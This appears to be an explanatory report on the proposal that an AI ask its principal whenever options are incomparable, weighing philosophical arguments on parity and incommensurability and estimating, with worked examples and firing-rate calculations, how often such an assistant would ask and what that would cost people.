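# Asking a person whenever options are incomparable: how often an AI would ask, and what it would cost people

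## The deferral rule and the objection that it would ask too often

The deferral rule is a proposal for how an AI system should make choices on other people's behalf. Under the rule, when no option is best but the options are not equally good either, the AI should stop and put the choice to its principal, the person or people it acts for. The proposal comes from philosophers who work on value and on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with human values. Its best-known advocate is Ruth Chang, professor of jurisprudence at Oxford. An obvious objection is that an AI following the rule might ask so many questions that people would stop giving them any thought.

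Suppose a couple ask an AI assistant to book them a long weekend, and it narrows the list to Lisbon and Barcelona. Lisbon is cheaper and quieter, Barcelona has better architecture, and nothing the assistant knows about fares, weather or the couple's habits puts one city ahead. *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?* (Wang 2025), later retitled *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses this pair of cities and also a much graver case from Jean-Paul Sartre. During the German occupation of France, a student asked Sartre whether to leave for England and join the Free French forces or stay with his mother, who had already lost her elder son in the war. An AI that followed the deferral rule would hand the decision back to the student, just as it would to the couple.

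### Equal, uncertain, incomparable, on a par

A choice can look like this for several reasons, and the rule concerns only some of them. The simplest is that the options are equal. Suppose two websites sell the same seat on the same flight at the same price. If either site cut its price by one euro, its offer would be the better choice. While the prices are the same, the assistant can pick one at random without involving the person.

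Uncertainty is different from incomparability. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an investor who wants the higher return from two stocks and lacks only the knowledge of which will deliver it. Goodman's test is whether the choice would still be difficult if the chooser knew everything relevant to it. Choosing between the stocks would not be, but choosing between a weekend in Lisbon and one in Barcelona might be, even with a perfect forecast of both.

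Two options are incomparable, in the broad sense that matters for the deferral rule, when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, describes someone who must choose between working as an accountant, which brings financial security, and working as a musician, which brings artistic pleasure. If the accountant's salary rose by 500 dollars a year, the musician's life would not have to be the worse option, as it would if the two had been equally good before the raise. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test. Many of them write "incommensurable" instead of "incomparable", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that James Griffin used "incommensurable" even for "trumping", where any amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of another. An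 AI could decide trumping cases without asking a person, since the option with more of the trumping value is better.

"On a par" is Chang's term. *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) gives the example of tasting lemon sorbet and apple pie when neither tastes better to you. A dollop of whipped cream improves the pie, but the pie still doesn't taste better than the sorbet, so the two were never equally tasty. Chang holds that you have nonetheless compared them. Each is better in some respects, neither is at least as good as the other overall, and they lie in the same neighbourhood of value. She reserves "incomparable" for options that cannot be compared at all. From here on, this report uses the word more broadly, for any two options where neither is at least as good as the other, so options on a par are always incomparable.

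These terms all describe how options relate to each other, while preferences belong to a person. They are complete if, for every pair of options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them, and incomplete if some pairs stay unranked. A shopper who prefers a crisp apple to a bruised one and a sweet orange to a dry one, but does not rank apples against oranges, has incomplete preferences. The usual mathematical treatment, which *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes from the economist Efe Ok, replaces a single utility function (a rule that gives each option a number) with a set of them. The person prefers *x* to *y* only if every function ranks *x* above *y*. If one function ranks the apple higher and another ranks the orange higher, the person has no preference between them. This differs from indifference, where each function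 gives both fruits the same number.

### What the rule's supporters ask for

Some technologists want machines to advise and never to decide. In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter in a 2024 collection on AI and morality, Chang argues that it is too late for that. Algorithms already determine who gets a mortgage and what news people read, and more such systems will follow, so the task is to make them safe. One established approach is to keep a "human in the loop", which can mean that a person must launch the weapon, can abort the strike, or sets the weights that a program gives to different factors. Chang would also have machines recognise hard choices, her name for choices between options on a par. Wang quotes, and goes on to criticise, Chang's rule that in such cases "a machine should halt its processing and await human input".

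Chang's version of the rule requires the AI to ask under narrower conditions than the general rule does. She thinks a machine may flip a coin under uncertainty, or where options can't be compared at all. When options are on a par, she thinks it may not do so on the basis of how they relate to one another, but she treats reasons from outside that relation, such as saving time, separately. A principal with forty questions waiting has an outside reason to let a coin decide some of them, and nothing in Chang's account of parity forbids it.

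*The Parity Model*, from the Oxford Faculty of Law, describes a first attempt to build the rule. In a one-year project funded by a British government grant for AI safety, Chang, the roboticist Nick Hawes and others are working with simplified "toy" models. Their main example is recruitment. The system applies the employer's criteria and, when two candidates are on a par, flags the case for the hiring committee. The committee says which values matter most, which settles the case and adjusts the algorithm for later ones. The number of questions depends a good deal on how far each answer carries over. A committee that had to settle the same trade-off for every vacancy would soon tire of it.

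Wang agrees that AI agents should be able to identify such choices and explains why current ones cannot. Designers usually make a system balance several objectives in one of two ways. The system can multiply each objective by a weight and add up the results. This gives every option a single score that must be higher than, lower than or equal to any other, so the system cannot represent two options as incomparable. Or it can keep every option that no other option beats on every objective, which computer scientists call Pareto optimisation. But this keeps a dismal hotel that costs one euro less than a splendid one, so it doesn't separate easy choices from hard ones. Wang prefers to use an ensemble, a group of models that weigh the objectives differently.

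Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reaches a similar conclusion using game theory. In its model, a robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a human, who then allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot tries to serve the human's preferences and has to learn them from the human's choices. If the human has two conflicting utility functions but must still give an answer, the model has them weight the two slightly differently on each occasion. Their answers then flip, and a perfectly rational person looks erratic. A robot that is sure of its own estimates has no reason to defer to someone erratic. But if the human can reply that the options are incomparable, and is rational, neither acting at once nor doing nothing is ever better than deferring.

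This result is weaker than the deferral rule, because it shows that asking is never a mistake without showing that it is required. Benavoli and colleagues expect their robot to defer "more frequently" than one that assumes complete preferences. But the extra questions would come from uncertainty, because it is difficult to estimate several utility functions at once. Their prediction therefore doesn't show how often incomparability alone would make an AI ask.

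Wang has a reservation about asking every time, because a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to the person in the driving seat would defeat its purpose. Driving involves many small trade-offs between speed, comfort and margin for error, and a passenger who had to decide each one might as well drive.

### The objection in five premises

The worry about the car becomes a more general argument once we consider how the questions affect the person. Its steps are as follows.

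1. Incomparability is pervasive: a large share of choices are between incomparable options.
2. So an AI that follows the deferral rule will ask its principal often.
3. Each question costs the principal something.
4. Frequent questions wear down the principal's attention.
5. Principals whose attention has worn down approve whatever the AI suggests, without judging it.

Therefore the rule defeats its purpose of keeping certain decisions with people. They end up approving the AI's decisions with little scrutiny, and doing so uses up their time and patience.

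The example of Wang's car uses only the first three steps, where the risk is to the car's purpose of sparing people the driving. The full argument puts the purpose of the rule itself at risk. If the argument holds only as far as premise 3, the rule is burdensome but works, and some principals will gladly accept the burden, as a patient choosing between treatments might. If the whole argument holds, they bear the burden without any benefit.

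The rule's supporters themselves say that hard choices are common, which is the objection's first premise. *Hard Choices* calls them an "important and ubiquitous" class, and Chang's chapter says "we humans face hard choices all the time". In Chang (2021), *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, many choices between jobs, spouses and government policies are on a par. Kozlovski speaks of a "wide range of cases". Supporters also can't easily limit the rule to momentous decisions. Goodman points out that a choice between a holiday in Italy and one in Ethiopia can be hard though little depends on it, and suspects that hard choices "might arise far more often than we might think". According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang's examples in a 2025 talk included whether to have children and whether to eat cereal or a doughnut.

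But none of these writers measures how often hard choices occur. Philosophers choose examples because they are hard, so even a long list of them does not show what share of all choices are hard. Premise 1 needs either an argument from the nature of value that incomparable pairs must be common, or evidence that people who were given the option to say "I can't rank these" did so at some measurable rate.

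Premise 2 moves from the choices people face to the decisions an AI makes, which are a different set. An assistant planning a trip might make 400 small decisions, most of them about things like which page to load or how to sort a list of flights. How often it asks depends on the firing rate, the share of its decisions that meet the trigger. At 1 per cent the couple would get four questions about their weekend, and at 25 per cent they would get a hundred, which is too many. Supporting the premise would require defining the trigger exactly, since the same 400 decisions can yield either rate under different definitions, and then applying it to a realistic run of decisions. It would also require allowing for answers that settle several questions at once. If the couple chose Lisbon, for example, the assistant would no longer need to ask about Barcelona.

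Answering a question takes time, interrupts whatever the person was doing, and may add the strain of deciding. The size of this burden needs evidence, and it should be compared with what the person would have borne anyway. Sartre's student was already agonising, so a question from an AI would have added little to his burden. The couple may even enjoy being asked. A wasted question, one whose answer the principal has no reason to care about or had already settled, burdens them with no benefit, so the premise needs measurements that separate wasted questions from welcome ones.

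Premise 4 seems to have the most familiar evidence behind it. Nurses and control-room operators who hear many alarms that need no action respond more slowly to later ones, or miss them, a pattern known as alarm fatigue. It is less clear whether this carries over to questions about incomparable options. Staff learn how often alarms are false, but a question about Lisbon and Barcelona can't be false in that sense, though it can be unnecessary. If attention falls because most signals need no action, rather than because there are many of them, then frequent questions would do little harm as long as most of them deserved an answer. The objection as stated therefore requires either that the number of questions alone reduces attention or that most of the AI's questions would be unnecessary.

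Rubber-stamping, approving a suggestion without judging it, is hard to observe when neither option is better. A doctor who approves a wrong dose leaves a visible error, but a couple who approve Barcelona make no error, whether they thought about it for a week or not at all. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show whether people are judging the suggestions. Premise 5 needs other evidence, such as how long people look before approving, or whether they notice when a suggestion contradicts something they said earlier. It also assumes that the AI makes a suggestion, but an AI can ask "Lisbon or Barcelona?" without recommending either. Chang has given a reason to think that something would be lost if an AI settled such choices, even where both options are good. In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, she compared such an AI to parents who steer a child towards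 medicine and a suitable marriage. Neither is a bad choice, but the child ends up with the parents' version of a life.

Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion depends on which alternative the rule is compared with. An AI that never asks leaves its principal to judge none of these decisions, so compared with that, even one question answered with care is a gain, whatever burden the other questions impose. The charge of self-defeat fits better when the alternative is a rule that asks less. Suppose a principal who gets 10 questions a week judges 90 per cent of them properly, which makes nine. If the share drops to 30 per cent at 30 questions, the number is still nine, and the other 21 questions have achieved nothing. If it drops to 10 per cent at 60 questions, the number falls to six. The objector has to show that the share falls at least in proportion to the rise in questions, because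 with a slower decline people would judge more decisions properly as questions were added.

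## What the small-improvement argument says about frequency

The best-known argument that incomparable options exist builds on the small-improvement test, and it usually starts from two careers. In a version by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a person could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose this person thinks carefully about both lives and makes three judgements:

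1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 a year is better than the same career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the musical one.

Now suppose that the ordinary legal career and the musical career are equally good. Then, by a form of transitivity, anything better than one is also better than the other. The better-paid legal career is better than the ordinary one, so it must also be better than the musical one. But the person has judged that it isn't. So the ordinary legal career and the musical career aren't equally good, and since neither is better, none of the three usual relations (better, worse, equal) holds between them.

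The improvement has to count towards whatever the comparison is about, which *Hard Choices* calls the "covering consideration". Another $1,000 makes law better as a career, but it may not add to the sense of purpose that law gives. An assistant's principals often set the covering consideration in their request. If the couple planning a weekend ask for the cheapest trip, Lisbon beats Barcelona, but it may not if they ask for the nicest one. The number of incomparable pairs an AI meets therefore depends partly on what people ask it for.

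### A band of unknown width

The conclusion is about one pair of careers, but it extends a little further. If the better-paid legal career were worse than music or equal to it, the ordinary one would be worse than music, contrary to the argument's premise. The better-paid career is therefore also incomparable with music, as is every legal career with a salary in between. These salaries form a band at least as wide as the largest raise that fails to settle the choice. The argument sets no upper limit on the band's width.

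Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, offers a version that doesn't rely on anyone's judgement of particular careers. In it, a legal salary rises dollar by dollar, from a level so low that music is clearly the better career to one so high that law is. It is hard to believe that a single dollar could take law from worse than music to better. If it can't, there must be some salary at which law is neither. The two careers can't be equal at that salary, because then fifty cents less would make law worse and fifty cents more would make it better, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart. This shows that there is a band of salaries at which the careers are incomparable, but guarantees a width of only one dollar.

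Suppose the legal jobs open to someone pay anything from $60,000 to $160,000, spread evenly over that range. If the band of salaries that makes a legal job incomparable with the musical career is $1,000 wide, one offer in a hundred falls in it, and if the band is $40,000 wide, forty in a hundred do. The small-improvement argument is equally sound in both cases, so we can't use it to work out how often offers are incomparable.

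Some examples suggest wide bands of incomparability. As Raleigh notes in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Ronald de Sousa's 1974 version concerned a woman who didn't prefer $1,000 to her virtue, or her virtue to $1,000, and felt the same about $1,500. Boot's *Problems of Incommensurability* describes a larger improvement, in a case where a health service can treat only 500 of 1,000 patients. Half are seriously ill and would each gain one quality-adjusted life year, a year of life weighted for health. The other half are less ill and would each gain two. Treating the sickest would produce 500 such years and treating the less ill would produce 1,000, but Boot thinks neither policy is better. He thinks it plausible that treating the less ill still wouldn't be better if its benefit doubled to 2,000 years, and calls this the "large improvement phenomenon". He also discusses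 Derek Parfit's claim that a person could rationally save either their own life or the lives of several strangers, whether there were two strangers or two thousand, which would make the band span a factor of a thousand.

Boot's empirical support is less direct. In a study by Erik Nord, well-informed people and medical professionals said how much total benefit they would give up to treat the sickest first, and their answers implied weights that differed by a factor of 70. That result is consistent with one wide band, but also with each person having a narrow band in a different place. An AI acting for a single patient would need to know how wide that patient's band is, while an AI acting for a hospital board would have to deal with the whole spread.

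Bands also have limits. Chang points out that a superb example of one kind of thing usually beats a pitiful example of another, however different the kinds are. Boot adds that options can be easy to compare even when their values share no unit of measurement, as they are if one value is clearly more important or one option's advantage is trivial. For example, a society with basic liberties and enough wealth ranks above a richer one without the liberties. Boot concludes that incomparable options are less common than values without a common unit, but does not estimate how much less common.

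### The case that such options are everywhere

In *Incommensurability and agency*, Raz (1999) made the boldest claim about frequency, calling the incomparability of options "a pervasive feature". His reasons have little to do with small improvements. He prefers a picture of human action in which reason normally rules out the bad options and leaves several acceptable ones, and the person simply chooses among them. He rejects the picture in which people normally do whatever they have most reason to do and cases with no best option are rare.

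In *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, Elson reconstructs an argument that reasons normally leave several options unranked. Only people's desires could plausibly rank nearly all the options that their other reasons leave unranked, but according to Raz, desires don't provide reasons. Unlike the small-improvement argument, this argument is about frequency, and if it succeeds, it supports the objection's first premise.

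Raz's argument doesn't transfer easily to an AI assistant, though, because an assistant is there partly to give people what they want. If the couple want to go to Barcelona and the assistant knows it, there is nothing to ask, even if Raz is right that wanting to go to a city is no reason to go there. His argument would lead an AI to ask often only if the AI ignored the desires of the person it acts for. Desires wouldn't decide every case, however. Elson gives the example of someone who wants both a short commute and a comfortable place to read, but has no settled view on how many minutes of travel an extra square metre is worth.

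Chang thinks it plausible that people very commonly judge that neither of two options is better, and she rests her case on everyday examples. *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* (Chang 2012) describes a single parent whose dream job is in another city, where the children would be less happy. Other people in the paper's examples must choose between spending their Saturdays on a political campaign and mentoring a child, or between putting a bonus towards a new car and giving it to Oxfam. Chang says these are hard choices when "filled out in the right ways", but they can be easy when filled out differently. If the new job were only slightly better and the children would be miserable for years, the parent should stay. So each example describes a type of choice, and the band determines how many real choices of that type are hard.

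She also limits the claim that such judgements are common to those that people make, or would make, in the abstract, "apart from any pragmatic need to choose". Someone may think that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was the more creative without ever having to act on that judgement. An AI meets only the comparisons that its tasks require.

The introduction to *Value Incommensurability*, edited by Andersson and Herlitz, says that examples of such choices "abound", and lists Sartre's student and whether deafness or muteness is worse for a person's health. It also says that people make many comparisons "without hesitation", like treating a gunshot wound before a sprained ankle or preferring a weekend in Paris to one in Slough. Both statements are plausible, but the objector needs to know what share of choices is of each kind.

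That proportion depends on whether we count pairs of options or decisions. Elson observes that the best option is often so obvious that people don't deliberate, but also imagines a town where five takeaways are better than all the others and incomparable with one another. Suppose the town has 40 takeaways and every other comparison is easy. Only 10 of the 780 possible pairs are incomparable, just over 1 per cent. Yet anyone ordering dinner there faces a hard choice every night, because the easy comparisons only eliminate places nobody would have picked. An AI that chooses well will spend much of its time comparing the best options, so incomparable pairs could be rare among all pairs and still common in the decisions it has to make.

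An AI could rarely skip asking on the grounds that the options are exactly equal. Elson challenges readers to think of two options that are better in different ways yet exactly equal overall, and thinks exact equality is likely only between practically identical things, such as cans of the same beans. If so, whenever an AI finds that neither of two different options is better, they are almost certainly incomparable.

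### Bananas and battlefields

Whether two options can be compared has little to do with how much is at stake. *Hard Choices* discusses a choice between desserts, then a patient's choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. The patient could judge that neither hurts less and that they don't hurt equally, just as a diner might judge that neither sorbet nor pie tastes better and that they don't taste equally good. Parfit compares sparing yourself a minute of discomfort with saving a million people from death or agony, which is an easy comparison even though the stakes are very high.

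Options can be incomparable whether the stakes are large or small, because incomparability depends on how their advantages trade off against each other. Making both sets of advantages a thousand times larger raises the stakes, but it need not make one set outweigh the other. In Elson's small-stakes example, two bunches of bananas are a pound each, and one is slightly riper and less bruised while the other is bigger. Neither bunch is better, and they aren't equal. An AI doing the weekly shop under the deferral rule would have to ask which to buy.

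Elson uses the banana example against an argument by Chang. Chang observes that people keep deliberating when they face hard choices but stop when they see that two options are equal, and that we find this reasonable. She infers that deliberation must do more than uncover facts, and that people can create new reasons by deliberating. Elson replies that people deliberate when it is worth the effort. It would be irrational to estimate a quality-adjusted weight for each banana with a notebook and a food scale, even though the bunches are incomparable. It can also be reasonable to keep thinking when one option already looks best. Elson once found what seemed to be the best travel insurance for a trip to Texas, kept searching for a while, and then bought the same policy.

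If Elson is right, incomparability alone is a poor guide to whether a choice deserves someone's attention. That helps the objector, because an AI following the rule would ask about small choices as well as large ones. People make far more small choices, and many of the extra questions would be wasted.

### Whether the critics' views would mean fewer questions

Several philosophers deny that the small-improvement argument proves that options are incomparable. Even if they are right, the assistant would still be unable to rank Lisbon and Barcelona. The deferral rule covers only incomparable options, so the number of questions would then depend on what the assistant should do when it cannot rank options for some other reason.

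Some critics blame vagueness. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, argues that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from cases where "better than" is too vague to give a verdict. John Broome's chapter in *Value Incommensurability* illustrates this by comparing a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange and those near the purple end definitely aren't, but there is no sharp boundary between the two groups. Broome thinks "better than" works the same way. Sartre's student might compare staying at home with many versions of leaving, from a safe journey to a nearly hopeless one. Some versions are better than staying and some are worse. For those in between, the answer depends on where we draw the line, and the meaning of "better" doesn't determine where that is.

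On the vagueness account, an AI that asked only when it was definite that neither option was better and that they weren't equal would never ask. An AI that asked whenever neither option was definitely better would ask just as often as before. The more serious challenge is that vagueness may remove the reason for asking. Elson holds that when it is indeterminate which of two options is best, choosing either is acceptable. *Hard Choices* agrees that this would follow, and treats it as a reason to reject the vagueness account, because people don't experience hard choices as matters to settle arbitrarily. But even if either choice is acceptable, the AI may not be entitled to make it. The student could accept that both options were permissible and still object if someone else flipped a coin and sent him to war.

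Broome also shows that arbitrary choices can do harm when they add up. Suppose the student could leave by a fairly safe route on one day, and stays. By the next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it. Neither choice looks wrong, but he ends up worse off than if he had left the first day. Broome argues that wherever we draw the line between routes that are better than staying and routes that are not, one of the choices was a mistake. If the safe route was better than staying, he should have taken it. If it wasn't, the dangerous route was worse than staying, and he should not have taken that. An AI that chose arbitrarily each day could harm its principal in the same way. It could avoid the problem without asking anyone, by keeping a record of what it had turned down.

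On Broome's view, cases in the vague zone can differ by degree, so an AI could ask fewer questions. Near the top of the zone, leaving is better than staying on almost every way of drawing the line. The AI could act alone in those cases and ask only about the ones in the middle.

Other critics argue that one career may really be better, and that a person who judges otherwise should say only "I don't know". Chang (2002) calls this objection "simple but powerful". Her reply begins with choices that the chooser's own judgment settles. If you taste a coffee and a tea and judge that neither tastes better to you, it is hard to see what you could have missed. Jeff McMahan suggested to her that the memory of one drink might fade while you taste the other, so she replaced the drinks with two dresses that you can see side by side. For other choices, she imagines a hiring committee that has read and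 argued over everything two philosophers have written, and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She thinks its members have positive evidence for that conclusion, not just a lack of evidence for any other.

The committee example is less convincing than the tea example, because all the members could have misjudged the work. In her 2012 paper, Chang concedes that choices where we have the last word are "not all that common" and are untypical of major life decisions. At best, she writes, they are "exceptions to what may be the rule" that hard choices are hard because we are uncertain. For larger choices she relies on practical certainty, which is enough confidence to act on, like your confidence on the way to work that you turned off the kitchen lights. Incomparability is therefore hardest to deny in only a small class of cases. Anyone who claims it is everywhere has to rely on choices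 between careers, cities or policies, where ignorance remains a plausible explanation of the difficulty.

An assistant often couldn't tell ignorance from incomparability, because in both cases it has studied the options and can't rank them. If it doesn't know how much the couple care about architecture, it should ask them. If it doesn't know whether an orchestra will still exist in ten years, the clarinettist probably doesn't either, so the assistant should investigate or estimate the odds. Treating these cases as ignorance rather than incomparability would therefore replace some questions with research, but it wouldn't reduce the number of questions about what people want.

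Donald Regan takes the strongest position of this kind. In the *Introduction* to a 1997 collection, Chang credits him with a "tenacious defense" of the view that any two options are either equal or one is better. As Raleigh reports, Regan thinks a fully rational person would never be justified in making the three judgements about law and music, and should conclude only that they are uncertain. On his view, an AI that asked only when options were truly incomparable would never ask.

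But Regan's view also makes arbitrary choices riskier. If everything is comparable, at most one legal salary makes law exactly as good as music. At every other salary in the band one career is better, and the person can't tell which. An AI that tossed a coin could therefore pick the worse career, and if the band is wide, it could be much worse. On Chang's view neither career is better within the band, so the AI couldn't make this mistake. Someone who agrees with Regan has more reason to want the decision made carefully, but asking the principal is worthwhile only if they are likely to judge better than the AI.

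Raleigh criticises the argument's logic. The three judgements about law and music conflict with two standard principles of rational choice taken together, transitivity and completeness (no unranked pairs). The usual argument keeps transitivity and gives up completeness. Raleigh points out that we could just as easily keep completeness and give up transitivity. Law and music would then be equally good, and so would music and the better-paid legal career, even though the better-paid legal career is better than the ordinary one. Raleigh is mildly inclined to keep transitivity, but thinks it needs independent support. The standard support is that people with circular preferences could be led to pay for a series of swaps that returned them to where they started. Defenders of such preferences reply that people who saw this coming could refuse to trade.

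If an engineer used the small-improvement test to decide when the AI should ask, it would ask equally often whether the options counted as equal or incomparable, because the test detects any tie that survives a raise. Without that trigger, the reversed argument seems the most likely of these views to stop the AI from asking, since the deferral rule lets it settle ties at random. That could leave the person worse off. The AI could exchange the better-paid legal career for music, and then music for the ordinary legal career. Each swap would be between equals, yet the person would end up earning $1,000 a year less for the same job.

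## How the firing rate depends on the trigger

An engineer building the deferral rule has to turn "the options are incomparable" into a test the AI can run on every choice. The literature suggests at least three such tests, and the strictest produces less than a tenth as many questions as the loosest for the same assistant on the same day.

Suppose an assistant shops and books for a household, choosing between two options 300 times a day. It scores each option on price and quality, with cheaper options scoring higher on price. Suppose also that the two scores are independent, so knowing which option is cheaper doesn't help predict which is nicer. In one choice, a plain hotel scores 9 for price and 3 for quality, and a comfortable one scores 5 and 8. The plain hotel leads by 4 points on price and trails by 5 on quality.

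### Asking unless one option wins on every criterion

Under the simplest test, the assistant acts alone only if one option is at least as good as the other on every criterion. Economists and computer scientists say such an option "dominates" the other, so we can call this the dominance trigger. Neither hotel dominates the other, so the assistant would ask.

Ignoring ties, each option has a one-half chance of winning any given criterion, so it wins all *d* criteria with probability (1/2)^d. The chance that either option dominates the other is therefore 2^(1−d), and the assistant asks in the remaining 1 − 2^(1−d) of cases. That is 50 per cent for two criteria, 75 per cent for three and 94 per cent for five. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, derived the same chance of dominance and tested it on artificial optimisation problems.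 The formula fitted well, and they attributed the small gaps to chance correlations between the criteria. Our household would get 150 questions a day with two criteria and 281 with five.

The assistant would ask more often with longer menus. With *n* options and *d* criteria, the option that is best on the first criterion has a 1/n chance of being best on each of the others, so the chance that one option is best on all of them is n^(1−d). For ten hotels and two criteria that is one in ten, so the assistant would ask 90 per cent of the time. It could first shorten the list by removing every option that another option dominates. In random menus of ten, Allmendinger and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of options remained with two criteria, about half with three, and more than 90 per cent with six. With six criteria, the assistant would therefore hand back nearly the whole menu.

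The dominance trigger also ignores how large each advantage is. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates, because the cake is better in one respect, but an AI wouldn't need to ask anyone which to choose.

Real criteria, however, don't behave like independent coin tosses. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, took pairs of chatbot replies from two datasets that developers use to train models to be safe. For each of 21 principles, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which reply, if either, followed it better. If the principles had been independent and had always favoured one reply, they would have conflicted in all but about one pair in a million. They conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent. In the other pairs, either all the principles that favoured a reply favoured the same one, or none favoured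 either. We can't apply that percentage to booking hotels, which is a different task, but the result shows that a long list of criteria need not push the firing rate towards 100 per cent.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) draws a less reassuring lesson from the same research, that conflict and indifference together cover a large part of the data and both call for someone's own judgment. Under the deferral rule, an assistant asks a person when its criteria conflict, but can pick at random when no criterion favours either option. Picking at random is safe only if the list of criteria is complete. Even where the principles agreed on a reply, the human annotators chose the other one in 29 per cent of cases in one dataset and 14 per cent in the other. Some annotators may have been careless, but others may have cared about something that wasn't among the 21 principles, and an assistant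 working from the same list would have gone ahead without asking them.

### Asking when acceptable trade-offs disagree

The dominance trigger in effect treats every trade-off between price and quality as acceptable, even one that gives quality no weight. A better test would include only the trade-offs that a reasonable person could make. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, define value much as a set of utility functions defines incomplete preferences. One option is better than another only if every permissible preference ordering ranks it higher, and the options are incomparable if the orderings disagree. These orderings usually come from the permissible ways of weighting the relevant criteria against each other.

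Wang's ensemble applies this idea. Each model uses one permissible weighting, and the AI acts alone only if all the models agree. We can call this the disagreement trigger. It passes the small-improvement test, because slightly improving one option usually won't make all the models favor it.

Suppose that for our household any weight on price from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, with the rest going to quality. The plain hotel leads by 4 points on price and trails by 5 on quality, so it wins when the weight on price is above 0.556. Because some permissible weightings favour the plain hotel and others the comfortable one, the assistant asks. If the plain hotel had led by only 1 point on price, it would have needed a weight above 0.83 to win. The assistant would then have booked the comfortable hotel without asking, although neither hotel dominated the other.

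We can draw each choice as an arrow on a graph, with the first option's lead on price as the horizontal part and its lead on quality as the vertical part. The first option dominates if the arrow points up and to the right, and the second dominates if the arrow points down and to the left. The other two quarters of the graph contain the conflicts, so the dominance trigger fires half the time.

A single weighting splits the graph with a straight line through the centre, separating the arrows that favour the first option from those that favour the second. A second weighting adds a second line, and the two weightings disagree about the arrows in two opposite wedges between the lines. If we draw the weightings as arrows too, the angle between them equals the angle of each wedge. Weights of 0.4 on price and 0.6 on quality make an arrow 56.3 degrees above the horizontal, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4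 make one at 33.7 degrees. Each wedge is therefore 22.6 degrees wide, and the two together take up 45.2 of the graph's 360 degrees. If every direction is equally likely, the disagreement trigger fires for 12.6 per cent of choices, or about 38 a day.

This calculation simplifies to the angle between the two weightings divided by 180 degrees. The result holds for any number of criteria, and *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023), a machine-learning paper, uses it in a proof. With two criteria, the weightings between the extremes add no questions, because the arrows they disagree about already lie between the outer two lines. In that case, Wang's AI would need only two models.

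The rate depends heavily on how wide the permissible range is:

| Permissible weights on price | Firing rate | Questions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 6.3% | 19 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 12.6% | 38 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 24.2% | 73 |
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 150 |

In the last row every weighting is permissible, so the disagreement trigger becomes the dominance trigger. The width of the range of permissible weightings plays the same role here as the width of the salary band in the small-improvement argument, and philosophy alone doesn't determine either width.

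It may be possible to measure how incomplete a person's preferences are. In *Comparative Incompleteness*, Karni and Vierø (2022) propose a measure for gambles, which is the gap between the highest and lowest sums of money that a person neither prefers to a gamble nor likes less than it. They also design payment schemes that reward people for reporting the gap honestly. An engineer could similarly ask our household below what saving they would definitely refuse the plain hotel, and above what saving they would definitely take it.

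The disagreement trigger copes much better than the dominance trigger with extra criteria. In the example, each weight can vary by a fifth either way from an even split. If the assistant scores a third criterion and the same leeway applies, the firing rate rises from 12.6 to 15.4 per cent, while the dominance trigger's rises from 50 to 75. (For three criteria, the rate is the distance around the edge of the set of weightings, in degrees, divided by 360.)

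### Asking only when the split is close

Hájek and Rabinowicz think that incomparability comes in degrees. They find Einstein and Bach incomparable in genius. Einstein and Chopin are also incomparable, but it is a little easier to favour Einstein, and easier still when he is compared with Schumann. Compared with Salieri, Einstein is the greater genius. They suggest measuring the degree by the share of permissible orderings that agree on how to rank the two options. If nearly all of them rank one option higher, that option is "almost better".

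This suggests a third test, the close-split trigger, under which the assistant asks only if a substantial share of the permissible weightings favours each option. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) lend it some support in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*. They write that if every permissible ranking except one favours an option, it doesn't seem implausible that we ought to choose that option. It would seem fussy for an assistant to interrupt its principal over the one exception.

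Suppose the assistant asks only when each option wins under more than a third of the weightings, and the weightings are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6. The plain hotel wins only above 0.556, which is 22 per cent of the range, so the assistant books the comfortable one without asking. It asks only when a choice's tipping point lies in the middle third of the range, between 0.467 and 0.533. The angle between those two weightings is 7.6 degrees, which gives a firing rate of 4.2 per cent, or about 13 questions a day.

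The close-split trigger's firing rate depends a good deal on the even spread. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow some orderings to count for more than others because they are more reasonable. If a weight of 0.5 counted for most and the others counted for steadily less, down to nothing at 0.4 and 0.6, the household would get about 7 questions a day. If only the two extreme weightings were permissible and they counted equally, every disagreement would be an even split, and the number would go back up to 38. So an assistant with just two scoring models can use the disagreement trigger but gains nothing from the close-split trigger.

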